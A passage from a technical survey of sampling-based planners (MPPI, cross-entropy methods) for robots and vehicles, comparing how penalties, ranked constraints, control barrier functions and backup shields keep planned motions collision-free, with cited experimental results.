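$$0.7^{30} \approx 0.00002,$$

or about 1 in 44,000. A batch of 1,000 samples contains a safe sequence only about 2% of the time, and the planner would need some 31,000 samples for an even chance of finding one. With 10 steps instead of 30, about 28 of 1,000 samples would be safe. But shortening the horizon brings back the problem of the heavy car that needs more steps to brake than its planner looks ahead.

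In practice, whether one step is safe depends on the steps before it. A vehicle in open ground stays safe for many steps whatever it does, and a planner that samples around its previous plan starts from a sequence that was safe a moment ago. If these effects raise the probability that each step is safe to 0.95, about 215 of 1,000 sequences are safe. Safe samples are therefore likely to be scarce when the planner starts up, when a gust has pushed the vehicle off its plan, or when a new obstacle appears.

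In *C-Free-Uniform*, Cao, Moorthy and colleagues (2025) simulated a wheeled robot among cluttered polygonal obstacles and found that only 5.6% of the trajectories that standard MPPI sampled were free of collisions. More samples did not help much. When the task was to find a single collision-free path to a nearby goal, MPPI succeeded in 4.9% of trials with 128 samples and 9.0% with 4,096.

### Ranking safety before reward

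A planner can still learn something from a batch of unsafe samples if it ranks them by how unsafe they are. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the choice of elites. Let $d$ be the cost budget and $\rho$ the elite fraction. In each iteration, their method sorts the samples by estimated cost and then applies one of two rules:

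- If less than a fraction $\rho$ of the samples is within the budget, the elites are the samples with the lowest cost, and reward plays no part in choosing them.
- Otherwise, the elites are the samples with the highest reward among those within the budget.

The search therefore moves towards the feasible region first, then improves the reward. Doubling all the task's rewards made the fixed weights in the previous section unsuitable, but it does not change this ranking, which uses no penalty weight.

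Wen and Topcu sample policies rather than action sequences, and their constraint limits an expectation. Because the method scores whole trajectories, that expectation can be the probability of an event. In one test, at least half of a robot's runs had to reach a goal region without ever entering a bad region. The method handles this chance constraint on the whole run without adding a marker to the state.

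Experiments on four combinations of objective and constraint compared constrained cross-entropy with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which improves a policy by following estimated gradients. Starting from an infeasible policy, constrained cross-entropy found feasible policies in all four, while CPO needed far more samples or converged to an infeasible policy. When both methods started from a feasible policy in one of the tasks, both left the feasible region, but constrained cross-entropy returned to it quickly. So even a method that ranks safety first can pass through unsafe policies while it searches, which is harmless in a simulator but matters if the trials take place on a real robot.

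Wen and Topcu also prove that the search converges with probability one, under assumptions that include a growing number of samples per iteration and shrinking updates. It may converge to a local optimum, and they do not prove that this optimum is feasible. A planner that runs ten iterations with a fixed number of samples before each action does not meet the convergence assumptions.

The same ranking works for action sequences. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) simulates a batch of sequences in each iteration. If enough of them are feasible, it selects the feasible sequences with the highest rewards. Otherwise, it selects the sequences with the lowest costs. After the last iteration, it uses the mean of the distribution it samples from as the plan.

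### Sampling inside the free space

Penalties, rejection and ranking all act on samples the planner has already drawn. Cao and colleagues instead change the sampling distribution so that more of the samples are safe to begin with. Their sampler takes a map of the robot's surroundings as input and aims to spread trajectories evenly over the places the robot can reach without colliding.

To define "evenly", they group states by how soon the robot can get to them. The safe level set $L_t$ contains the states whose earliest collision-free arrival time is $t$. The target is a uniform distribution over this set at each time, so the probability of finding the robot in a region $A$ is

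$$P_t^{*}(A) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A \cap L_t)}{\mathrm{vol}(L_t)}.$$

To compute action probabilities that approximate this target, Cao and colleagues divide the state space into cells, connect the cells by collision-free moves, and remove cells from which every continuation within the horizon ends in a collision. They then treat probability as a flow through this network and use a maximum-flow algorithm to calculate how much should go along each connection. This calculation is too slow to run while driving, so they train a neural network to predict its result from the map. Even offline, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. They therefore fixed the speed at 2.5 metres per second during training and used a horizon of only six steps.

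At run time, the network proposes steering sequences using half of the sampling budget. The controller picks the best one as its nominal plan, then uses the other half of the budget to refine steering and acceleration with standard MPPI.

With the learned sampler, 47% of trajectories were free of collisions, against the 5.6% of standard MPPI. The success rates rose as well.

| Task | Samples | Standard MPPI | With learned sampler |
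|---|---|---|---|
| Find one safe path to a nearby goal | 128 | 4.9% | 43.8% |
| Find one safe path to a nearby goal | 4,096 | 9.0% | 74.8% |
| Drive across the whole environment | 128 | 29.3% | 48.3% |
| Drive across the whole environment | 4,096 | 33.0% | 57.4% |

In both tasks, the learned sampler did better with 128 samples than standard MPPI did with 4,096. But it succeeded in just 57.4% of the drives across the environment, and a perfect local map raised that to only 59.2%. Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to obstacles such as U-shaped dead ends, which a planner with a short horizon cannot handle.

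The map-based sampler also had a smaller advantage on a real robot. In ten trials at each of three sampling budgets, it succeeded 90%, 100% and 90% of the time, the same as an older sampler that spreads trajectories evenly without using the map. A variant of MPPI with heavy-tailed noise succeeded 40%, 80% and 60% of the time. The map-based sampler found shorter paths, but on this one indoor course, spreading the samples out seems to have mattered more for success than using obstacle locations.

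A better sampler makes safe plans easier to find, but the final refinement still treats obstacles as penalties, so the controller can choose an unsafe plan.

### Two good routes and a bad average

Averaging can produce an unsafe plan even when every sample that contributes to the average is safe, because the path halfway between two safe paths may lead through a pit. MPPI averages samples at every step, and so does CEM when it returns its mean.

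A planner that averages safe action sequences can produce an unsafe plan. This can happen, for example, with a vehicle whose position is the sum of its moves, so that averaging actions also averages paths. An obstacle extends 1 unit to either side of the straight line to the goal, and the safe samples pass it 1.5 units from the line, some on the left and some on the right. If the samples on both sides are equally good and equally common, their average offset is zero and the plan goes through the middle of the obstacle.

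The average clears the obstacle only if the weights strongly favor one side. If the left-hand samples carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the average passes $1.5\,(2w-1)$ units to the left of the line. This distance must exceed 1 to clear the obstacle, so $w$ must be above 5/6. With equal numbers of samples on each side, MPPI reaches that threshold when the left route's reward is higher by $\beta \ln 5$, or about 1.6 times the temperature.

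Drawing more samples does not help either, because the average is what MPPI sets out to compute. Williams and colleagues derive the method from an ideal distribution over action sequences,

$$q^{*}(V) \propto \exp\big(R(V)/\beta\big)\, p(V),$$

where $p$ is a reference distribution such as random noise around zero action. They then look for the Gaussian of fixed covariance that is closest to $q^{*}$, and its mean is the mean of $q^{*}$. When $q^{*}$ has one peak on each side of an obstacle, its mean can lie between them, where $q^{*}$ itself is close to zero. A small batch may break the tie by chance, whereas a large one estimates the unsafe mean more accurately.

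Lowering the temperature helps if one side is at least slightly better, but the plan then depends on fewer samples. The planner can instead return a sequence it has already simulated. Cao and colleagues' controller does this midway, choosing the single best trajectory before MPPI refines it. A planner can also keep the average and simulate it before using it, which adds one simulation to a thousand. Barrier functions and shields, which the next section explains, check the chosen action.

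### When no sample satisfies every constraint

A batch of sampled action sequences may contain no fully safe sequence, either because the planner has not found one or because none exists. The planner must output an action in both cases, and existing methods choose it in quite different ways.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, used constrained cross-entropy to tune a driving controller at a simulated intersection. When the search occasionally found no feasible controller, they used a default that stands still before the intersection, which was safe there but earned no reward. *LS3* loosens the constraint instead. It requires plans to pass a learned test of whether states are safe. If no sampled plan passes, it multiplies the test's threshold by 0.8 and restarts the search. After three failures, a threshold of 0.8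 falls to about 0.41.

When a planner can't satisfy all of its constraints, it also has to choose which to violate. Lindner and colleagues rank candidates by the number of constraints they violate, then by the size of the violations, and then by reward. Hitting a pedestrian therefore counts as one violation, the same as crossing a lane marking. Penalty weights can reflect how serious each violation is, but only if they are large enough for every combination of violations that may occur.

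Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, replace the weights with an order of priority. Their method, TierCEM, gives every constraint a margin that is positive when a sequence satisfies it. In each iteration, it selects the elites as follows:

1. Keep the samples that satisfy the highest-priority constraint. Among these, keep the ones that satisfy the next constraint, and continue down the list.
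2. If a constraint would remove all the remaining samples, stop there. Take as elites the remaining samples that come closest to satisfying it, and ignore the constraints below it.
3. If some samples satisfy every constraint, take as elites those with the largest margin on the last one.

Progress towards the goal is one of the constraints on the list. Suppose the order is progress, obstacle, lane, and 500 of 1,200 samples make progress. If 40 of these also avoid the obstacle but none stays in the lane, TierCEM ranks the 40 by how far they leave the lane and refits its Gaussian to the best 24. A sample that stays in the lane but hits the obstacle stays excluded. At the end, TierCEM returns the best elite instead of the mean, which also avoids the averaging failure.

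Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested this on a plane where a lane leads to the goal and a disc-shaped forbidden region blocks the lane, so every route to the goal violates either the lane constraint or the obstacle constraint. They gave progress the highest priority and ran 20 random seeds with the obstacle constraint ranked above the lane constraint, then 20 with it ranked below. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the results for these two rankings in that order.

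| Method | Reached the goal | Broke the higher-priority constraint | Broke the lower-priority constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | 20 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 20 and 20 |
| Constrained cross-entropy | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Equal penalty weights | 20 and 20 | 20 and 11 | 12 and 20 |
| Separately tuned weights | 20 and 20 | 0 and 0 | 20 and 20 |

No route satisfied both constraints, so constrained cross-entropy did not send the vehicle to the goal, which was correct for the problem as posed. With equal weights, the order of the constraints has no effect, and the vehicle behaved much the same in both results. It cut through the forbidden disc in all 40 runs and left the lane in 23. Changing the common weight did not help. At every value from 0.05 to 2, the vehicle entered the disc in all 20 runs, and at 5 it reached the goal in only two.

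Separately tuned weights of 0.5 on the more important constraint and 0.02 on the other matched TierCEM, but the two methods differ in how much tuning they need. When the obstacle constraint had priority, every tested weight ratio from 25:1 to 1.4:1 kept violations of that constraint to two runs or fewer. When the lane constraint had priority, a ratio of 5:1 led to 6 violations and a ratio of 2.5:1 led to 15.

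TierCEM has no weights to tune, but its record of zero violations comes from one layout and one set of parameters, and it did worse when either changed. With an initial variance of 0.75 instead of 1, it reached the goal in two of five runs when the obstacle constraint had priority and in none when the lane constraint did. Quadrupling the number of samples did not help. When it executed eight actions before replanning instead of four, it broke the higher-priority obstacle constraint in four of five runs. It also broke that constraint in two of ten runs when two overlapping discs blocked the way.

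### Exact and learned constraint estimates

The second test was Push-T, a simulated task in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The tool again had to stay in a lane and avoid a forbidden zone. In one version, the planner used the simulator's exact state. In the other, it used a learned world model that predicts compressed image features, and a small neural network estimated the probability of a violation from these features. Each table entry gives two averages over 20 runs, first for the exact version and then for the learned one.

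| Method | Final distance to target (pixels) | Steps in forbidden zone | Steps outside lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM, obstacle above lane | 20.6; 58.0 | 0.5%; 10.4% | 64.8%; 66.4% |
| TierCEM, lane above obstacle | 22.3; 45.3 | 44.0%; 54.3% | 10.3%; 3.2% |
| Constrained cross-entropy | 21.3; 105.1 | 0.4%; 0.4% | 0.2%; 1.6% |
| Equal weights | 17.3; 21.6 | 19.5%; 34.8% | 15.3%; 19.9% |
| Weights 0.5 obstacle, 0.02 lane | 15.0; 46.5 | 1.2%; 12.0% | 71.7%; 79.2% |
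| Weights 0.02 obstacle, 0.5 lane | 18.1; 14.9 | 29.9%; 47.4% | 11.7%; 26.4% |

Reversing the order of TierCEM's constraints reversed which one it mostly broke, with both exact and learned estimates. With exact estimates, constrained cross-entropy got the block as close to the target as TierCEM did while rarely breaking any constraint, so the constraints did not really conflict. TierCEM still spent about 65% of its steps outside the lane. It gives up a constraint whenever no sample in the current batch satisfies both that constraint and all those ranked above it, even if such a sequence exists.

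TierCEM's advantage appeared when Roldan Sanchez and colleagues moved the target further away. At the largest distance, TierCEM ended an average of 31 pixels from the target, compared with 88 for constrained cross-entropy, but most of TierCEM's steps were still outside the lane.

With learned estimates, TierCEM no longer reliably met the highest-ranked safety constraint. It spent 10.4% of its steps in the forbidden zone even with the obstacle above the lane, and the results varied widely between runs. Constrained cross-entropy stayed safe but hardly moved the block towards the target. Smaller batches may explain part of this change, because the planner now drew 300 samples per iteration instead of 1,200.

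In a smaller test on the plane, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues examined two kinds of error separately. When they added noise to otherwise exact margins, TierCEM became too cautious and never arrived. With exact margins but an 80% error in speed in the planner's dynamics model, it arrived and violated constraints in three of five runs.

In a version of Push-T where the constraints, an obstacle and the edge of the workspace, were compatible, the order made almost no difference, and constrained cross-entropy performed about as well as TierCEM. The case for an explicit order therefore rests on situations where the constraints conflict, or where they are compatible but the planner has too few samples to find action sequences that satisfy them all.

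### Who decides what comes first

In TierCEM, the designer ranks the constraints. A ranking such as "obstacle above lane" is easier to inspect than a set of weights, as are the budgets that Ramirez and colleagues favour for accountability.

But the position of progress in the ranking mattered most in these experiments, more than the order of the two spatial constraints. TierCEM reached the goal only because progress ranked above both. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ranked progress last, the vehicle stood still and failed to reach the goal in all ten runs in each of four layouts. Ranking progress above a safety constraint lets the planner break that constraint whenever it finds no other way to advance. In the tests with learned estimates, any predicted reduction in the distance to the goal counted as progress, so the rule as written would permit a collision for a predicted gain of one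 centimetre.

For a vehicle among people, a more defensible order would be obstacle, progress, lane. As long as some sample makes progress without a collision, TierCEM keeps the same samples with this order as with progress first. If no sample does, the planner with progress first picks the sequence with the shallowest collision among those that advance, whereas with the obstacle first it picks the collision-free sequence that comes closest to advancing, which may mean waiting. Waiting becomes a problem if the road stays blocked, and the operator has to decide whether a person should then take over.

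Ranking constraints in a strict order also rules out sensible compromises. If the top constraint is one metre of clearance, the planner will leave the road to avoid passing at 99 centimetres. Designers can split the constraint in two, with "no contact" at the top and "one metre of clearance" further down, but they have to think of the case in advance.

Ranking a constraint first doesn't help once the vehicle can no longer satisfy it. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues repeated the planar test with a body that has momentum, ranking obstacle avoidance first and leaving progress out of the ranking. The body started 1.6 units from the obstacle, a disc. At a speed of 1.4, it needed 0.82 units to stop and went round the disc. At a speed of 2, it needed 1.67 units to stop and clipped the disc.

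## How do barrier functions and backup plans keep sampled plans safe?

In the momentum test, the faster body clipped the disc because it could no longer stop in time. To avoid such failures, a planner must keep the vehicle out of states from which it can no longer stay safe. A control barrier function limits how fast the vehicle may use up its safety margin, while a backup plan ensures that a safe continuation, such as braking to a stop, is always available. Both can enforce a pointwise constraint if the dynamics model is correct.

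### The barrier condition

A control barrier function (CBF) $h$ gives every state a number that is non-negative on a safe set. In discrete time, each step must satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Suppose $h$ is the distance to a wall, the vehicle is 2 metres away, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The next distance must be at least 1.8 metres, so the vehicle may close at most 0.2 metres in this step. If it closes the full 0.2 metres, it may close at most 0.18 metres in the next step. After $k$ steps, at least $2 \times 0.9^k$ metres remain, which is about 70 centimetres after 10 steps and 1 centimetre after 50. The vehicle never reaches the wall while the condition holds. A larger $\alpha$ lets it approach faster.

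The condition also applies outside the safe set. If a gust pushes a vehicle half a metre past a boundary, $h$ is −0.5 and the next value must be at least −0.45, so the vehicle must move back towards the boundary.

Checking the condition requires predicting only one step, whereas a planner without a barrier must predict far enough ahead to detect a collision. But $h$ is a valid barrier only if every state in the safe set has an available action that satisfies the condition.

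### Why distance alone is not enough

Distance to the wall fails this test for a vehicle with limited brakes. Suppose the vehicle can brake at no more than 5 m/s² and picks an action every 0.1 seconds. The table shows the effect of full braking from 2 metres away, where the condition allows the vehicle to move up to 0.2 metres closer to the wall.

| Speed | Closed in the next step | Meets the condition? | Braking distance | Can stop in time? |
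|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.175 m | Yes | 0.4 m | Yes |
| 4 m/s | 0.375 m | No | 1.6 m | Yes |
| 6 m/s | 0.575 m | No | 3.6 m | No |

At 4 m/s, no action meets the condition, even though the vehicle can still stop. At 6 m/s, the vehicle will hit the wall whatever it does, even though $h$ is still 2.

A better barrier subtracts the braking distance:

$$h(s) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}},$$

where $d$ is the distance, $v$ the speed towards the wall and $a_{\max}$ the strongest braking. Full braking reduces $d$ and the braking distance by the same amount, so $h$ stays constant and the vehicle can always meet the condition. At 2 metres and 4 m/s, $h$ is 0.4 and may fall to 0.36, which requires braking at about 4.5 m/s². If rain halves the available braking, $h$ in the same state is −1.2, so a valid barrier has to reflect the actual brakes.

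The formula is simple for one vehicle and one wall. For more complicated systems, Hamilton-Jacobi methods compute the safe set numerically, but *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (Yin, So and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of these methods at about five state variables. The paper also reports that many papers on barriers in MPC use functions that correctly mark unsafe states but do not ensure that an action can always meet the condition. The safety theorem does not apply to such functions.

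### Always being able to stop

A planner can also stay safe without a formula for $h$ if every plan ends in a *terminal safe set*, where the vehicle can remain safely forever. Among fixed obstacles, this set can consist of all states in which the vehicle is stopped and clear of the obstacles.

Suppose a ten-action plan avoids every obstacle and ends at a standstill. After the first action, the remaining nine actions followed by "stay put" form a new ten-action plan that is also safe and ends at a standstill. The planner therefore always has a feasible plan at the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. A sampling planner should keep this leftover plan among its candidates, because a fresh random batch may contain no feasible plan.

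The terminal set restricts what the vehicle can do. If it brakes at 5 m/s² and its 1.5-second plan must end with it stopped, it can never travel faster than 7.5 m/s, even on an empty road. A longer horizon raises this limit but requires more computation. The right terminal set depends on the vehicle and its surroundings. A car stopped on a level crossing is not safe, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its terminal set might be a holding circle.

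With a backup plan, the main plan doesn't have to end at a standstill. For each proposed action, the planner simulates the backup from the state the action would lead to. It accepts the action if the simulated vehicle avoids all obstacles and reaches the terminal set within a fixed time. A shield built on this check needs a simulator and a backup policy, but no explicit barrier function.

How much such a shield permits depends on its backup. A vehicle at 6 m/s might be able to swerve round a narrow post 2 metres ahead, but a shield whose only backup is braking would have made it slow down earlier. In *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, Safari and Hoagg (2026) therefore optimise the route to the terminal set along with the rest of the plan. If such a set is known, their optimisation always has a solution, even with limits on the actions. In 100 trials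 with a wheeled robot in a dense environment, the method had no safety violations. It also reached the goal more often and took less computing time than nonlinear MPC and two barrier-based filters.

### Shield-MPPI

The easiest way to add a barrier to MPPI, which averages sampled action sequences by quality, is to penalise samples that break the barrier condition. Yin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral*, charge each simulated step

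$$C \max\{(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t) - h(s_{t+1}),\; 0\},$$

where $C$ is a penalty weight. The charge starts before a collision, so the planner can use a shorter horizon. A second layer then repairs the averaged plan. It changes the first few actions by gradient steps that reduce any remaining shortfall in the barrier condition, and the vehicle executes the first repaired action.

Yin, Dawson and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays in the safe set if every executed action meets the condition, but their algorithm does not guarantee that every action will. To run in real time, it stops the repair after a fixed number of gradient steps, even if the condition is still not met. They call the repair an effective heuristic.

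The barrier $h$ in the Shield-MPPI experiments is also incomplete because it ignores speed and heading. It is the square of the track's half-width minus the square of the car's distance from the centre line, so a car at the edge, pointing outwards at 7 m/s, still has a non-negative $h$. *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, which shares three authors with the Shield-MPPI paper, criticises distance-based barriers that ignore control limits.

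The method still made a large difference when Yin, Dawson and colleagues simulated a one-fifth-scale racing car with random disturbances. They deliberately gave all planners a poorly designed objective. They counted scraping the edge of the track as a collision, and hitting it and stopping as a crash.

| Planner | Crash rate | Collisions per lap | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield-MPPI | 2% | 0.13 | 5.04 m/s |
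| Stochastic MPC with covariance steering | 8% | 0.14 | 4.72 m/s |
| MPPI with a CVaR-based risk penalty | 15% | 0.38 | 5.13 m/s |
| MPPI with perfect tracking | 31% | 0.74 | 4.94 m/s |
| Standard MPPI | 46% | 1.02 | 4.90 m/s |

With perfect tracking, the car always reaches the predicted next state, whatever the disturbance. It still crashed in 31% of runs, which suggests that the poor objective caused more of the crashes than the disturbances did.

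On the real car, Yin, Dawson and colleagues added disturbances that the model did not include. They ran each planner with 10,000 samples on a graphics card and with 20 samples on an ordinary processor.

| Planner | Samples | Plans per second | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 10,000 | 150 | 4.30 m/s | 6.31 m/s |
| Shield-MPPI | 10,000 | 55 | 4.78 m/s | 7.21 m/s |
| MPPI | 20 | 235 | 2.60 m/s | 4.50 m/s |
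| Shield-MPPI | 20 | 220 | 4.61 m/s | 6.99 m/s |

Shield-MPPI with 20 samples drove faster than standard MPPI with 10,000, and Yin, Dawson and colleagues report no collisions. The barrier seems most useful when samples are scarce. In simulation, too, the repair layer prevented the most collisions when the planner had few samples and a short horizon.

Even a perfect barrier could not have ruled out crashes under the simulation's Gaussian noise. Under such noise, a planner can require the barrier condition to hold on average, which limits the probability of leaving the safe set. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) gives bounds on this probability, though they can be loose. Suppose that $h$ starts at 1, its noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 per step, and it never falls more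 than 0.5 below its expected value in one step. If the expected value of $h$ never decreases, an earlier bound quoted in the paper limits the risk over 100 steps to 27%. If $h$ may fall by 2% per step on average, the bound is 97%, which is nearly useless. Kaypak and colleagues derive a second bound that can be tighter when large shocks are possible but rare.

### A filter inside every rollout

Rabiee and Hoagg (2024), in *Guaranteed-Safe MPPI Through Composite Control Barrier Functions for Efficient Sampling*, argue that barrier penalties leave many samples unsafe and that the planner may accept small violations in exchange for better performance. So they put a safety filter inside the dynamics model. MPPI samples desired actions, and at every simulated step the filter changes the action as little as necessary before the simulated robot carries it out. The same filter runs on the real robot,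 so it also corrects the average of the sampled actions when that average would have led into an obstacle.

A filter used without a planner is based only on the current moment, so it may steer the robot into a dead end. If the planner doesn't account for the filter, it predicts motions that the robot will not carry out. When MPPI applies the filter during sampling, its scores include the effect of every correction.

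The filter works in continuous time, where the barrier condition becomes $\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$. For a desired action $v$, let $\omega$ be the value of $\dot h + \alpha h$, and let the vector $c$ describe how strongly each component of the action changes $\dot h$. The filtered action is

$$u = v + \frac{c\,\max(0,\,-\omega)}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + h^2/\gamma}.$$

For example, a planner might propose driving a robot towards a wall at 3 m/s, where the robot sets its speed directly and $\alpha = 1$ per second. At the wall, $h$ is 0 and the filter reduces the speed to 0. Two metres from the wall, the plain barrier condition would allow 2 m/s. The constant $\gamma$ relaxes the condition away from the boundary, and with $\gamma = 4$ the filter allows 2.5 m/s. The filter is a formula, so the planner does not have to solve an optimisation problem at each simulated step.

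A single formula requires a single barrier, so Rabiee and Hoagg merge all the constraints with a smooth approximation of the minimum:

$$h_\rho = -\frac{1}{\rho}\ln\sum_j e^{-\rho h_j}.$$

A robot that starts in the resulting safe set provably stays there. The proof assumes that the model is exact and the action enters it linearly, that control is continuous, and that wherever the robot would otherwise leave the set, some action can still raise the barrier function's value. The method was demonstrated in simulation on a wheeled robot with limits on its position and speed.

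The proof also assumes that actions can be arbitrarily large. When the action is an acceleration, the method converts a position limit into a speed limit that grows with distance, for example $v \le 2d$, where $d$ is the distance to a wall. A vehicle 2 metres from the wall may drive towards it at 4 m/s, but staying within the limit then requires braking at 8 m/s². A vehicle that can brake at only 5 m/s² cannot do that, so the theorem does not cover it.

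### How a smooth barrier can close a gap

The smooth minimum is always below the true minimum when there are several barriers. The difference is largest when several have nearly equal values, as they do halfway between two obstacles. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) shows that when two barriers are equal, the smooth minimum is $\ln 2/\rho$ below the true one. In one example, the true barrier at the centre of a gap is 0.606. With $\rho = 1$, the smooth barrier is $0.606 - 0.693 = -0.087$, so the filter treats the gap as closed. With $\rho = 2$, it is 0.259 and the gap is open. Drawing more samples cannot help while the gap is closed, because the filter keeps every sampled trajectory out of it.

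Exact-Safe MPPI uses the true minimum of the barriers, which has a kink wherever two barriers are equal. If the filter considered only one of them there, its correction could violate the other. Coker and Cui therefore enforce the conditions for all barriers whose values are within a small tolerance of the minimum. At every simulated step, they find the closest acceptable action by solving a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, which takes more computation than evaluating a formula.

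The theorem guarantees that the state stays in the full certified set in continuous time, provided that the quadratic program always has a solution. Some action must therefore always satisfy all the barrier constraints at once. The program does not include actuator limits.

Coker and Cui tested the gap effect in 4,950 simulated runs, 4,400 of which used the smooth barrier with different gap widths and values of $\rho$.

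| True barrier in the gap × $\rho$ | Runs | Passed through the gap | Deadlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.693 | 1,050 | 0% | 99.6% |
| 0.693 to 1 | 350 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 1 or more | 3,000 | 100% | 0% |

None of the 4,950 runs violated a safety constraint, so the conservative barrier stopped the vehicle without endangering it. In the narrowest circular gap, which Coker and Cui excluded from the count, the exact version crossed in 60% of runs but never reached the goal.

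A larger $\rho$ opens the gap, but very large values cause numerical errors. In a second simulation with nine constraints and 400 runs per setting, the smooth barrier produced no violations with $\rho$ at 5, 20 or 50, but 34 at 200 and 53 at 1,000. The exact version produced none, while a filter that considered only the lowest barrier violated constraints and made the controls chatter. At $\rho = 50$, two equal barriers lower the smooth minimum by only 0.014, so a well-chosen $\rho$ solves most of the problem, and the main advantage of the exact minimum is that the designer doesn't have to choose $\rho$.

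### Learned barriers

Yin, So and colleagues train a neural network to act as the barrier when there is no convenient formula. They evaluate a given policy from different states and train the network on the results. The network takes the vehicle's whole state as input, including its speed, and its training accounts for control limits. The barrier therefore summarises what happens beyond the planning horizon, so the planner does not have to simulate it.

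They also change how MPPI uses its samples, because a strict barrier can give nearly every sample a weight of zero, which wastes most of the computation. Their method borrows from particle filters, which track a moving object with many weighted guesses and replace the bad ones with copies of better ones. It resamples during the rollout, so sequences that break the barrier condition continue from safe ones. This makes the planner efficient enough to run in real time on an ordinary processor.

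The network only approximates a valid barrier, so Yin, So and colleagues do not claim exact recursive feasibility. The averaged plan may also violate the barrier condition unless the set of acceptable plans is convex. The team reports that its planner was safer than existing sampling-based planners on two simulated tasks and on the same type of racing car as before, even with objectives designed to encourage unsafe driving.

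### Shielding the candidates and their average

*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) uses backup plans instead of barriers. Its planner starts from a random plan and improves it over 100 rounds. In each round, it perturbs the current plan to create 20,000 candidates, scores them and moves towards their weighted average. The perturbations shrink as the rounds proceed.

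Before scoring, every candidate goes through a *shielded rollout*:

1. Simulate the candidate's next action.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the backup avoids all obstacles and ends in the terminal safe set, accept the action and go on to the next one.
4. Otherwise, reject the action and follow the backup for the rest of the horizon.

Suppose the vehicle from the earlier example is 2 metres from the wall and a candidate plan keeps it moving at 4 m/s. After one step, it would be 1.6 metres away, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop, so the shield accepts the action. A second step would leave only 1.2 metres, so the shield rejects that action and brakes. The barrier with $\alpha = 0.1$ would have required braking at about 4.5 m/s² one step earlier. This kind of shield intervenes later and more abruptly than such a barrier.

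Because every candidate is now safe, the planner can score them by task performance alone. The average of the candidates may still lead into an obstacle, so the planner also runs the final plan through the shielded rollout. In that case, the shield would stop the vehicle in front of the obstacle, safely but short of the goal.

Kim and colleagues prove that a vehicle that starts in the terminal set, such as a parked vehicle, stays safe forever. The shield accepts an action only after finding a working backup from the next state, so when it rejects an action, the backup it found one step earlier still works. The proof assumes an exact, noise-free model and a known backup policy. The same argument applies to a moving vehicle that replans, if it keeps the last backup that passed the check.

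They tested the method on simulated parking among 36 obstacles, with 100 trials for each of three vehicles. A trial also counted as unsafe if the trailer jackknifed. The comparison planner was identical except that it penalised unsafe states instead of using the shield. Each entry gives the result with penalties first, then with the shield.

| Vehicle | Success | Unsafe trials | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
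| Car, direct speed control | 100%; 100% | 0%; 0% | 0.33 s; 0.32 s |
| Tractor-trailer, direct speed control | 64%; 100% | 36%; 0% | 0.55 s; 0.58 s |
| Tractor-trailer, acceleration control | 81%; 98% | 19%; 0% | 0.58 s; 1.63 s |

The third vehicle is the most informative test because it controls acceleration and needs distance to brake, whereas the first two can set their speed to zero at once. Its backup must simulate the whole braking manoeuvre, which raises the computing time to 1.63 seconds on a high-end graphics card, despite the paper's general claim of sub-second planning. That is fast enough for parking but too slow for a racing car that replans 55 times a second.

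Other ways of making the candidates safe did worse. When gradient steps moved trajectories away from obstacles, 43% of the trials with the second vehicle were unsafe, and the vehicle could not always follow the altered paths. Replacing each action with the nearest safe one took 33 minutes for the car, even with only six obstacles, and exceeded the one-hour limit for both tractor-trailers. Kim and colleagues also rule out solving quadratic programs for every candidate, because with 50 steps per candidate, their planner would have to solve 100 million of them for each plan. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) later combined the backup shield with a learned world model in *JEPA-Shield*, which a later section covers.

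### Violations between two checks

All of these planners check predicted states only at separate instants, so they can miss a collision that happens in between. Suppose a vehicle drives at 4 m/s and the planner checks its position every 0.25 seconds. The vehicle could be half a metre before a thin post at one check and half a metre past it at the next. Its distance to the post is the same both times, so the discrete barrier condition holds even though the vehicle has driven through the post.

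Kim and colleagues use steps of 0.25 seconds and explicitly assume that motion between consecutive safe states is also safe. For a point-sized vehicle, a designer can justify this assumption by enlarging every obstacle by half the greatest distance the vehicle can travel in one step. At a top speed of 2 m/s, this adds 0.25 metres to each side of an obstacle, which may close narrow gaps between obstacles.

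Continuous-time barriers have a related problem, because a digital controller holds each action constant until its next update. An action that meets the condition at the start of this interval may violate it before the end. Coker and Cui acknowledge that their theorem does not extend to discrete simulation steps. In their tests, updating the filter every 2 milliseconds kept the executed motion inside the certified set.

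Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, tighten the condition instead. If the action directly affects $\dot h$, their requirement at the start of an interval of length $\Delta t$ can take the form

$$\dot h \;\ge\; -\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda \Delta t}}{\Delta t}\,h \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}M\,\Delta t,$$

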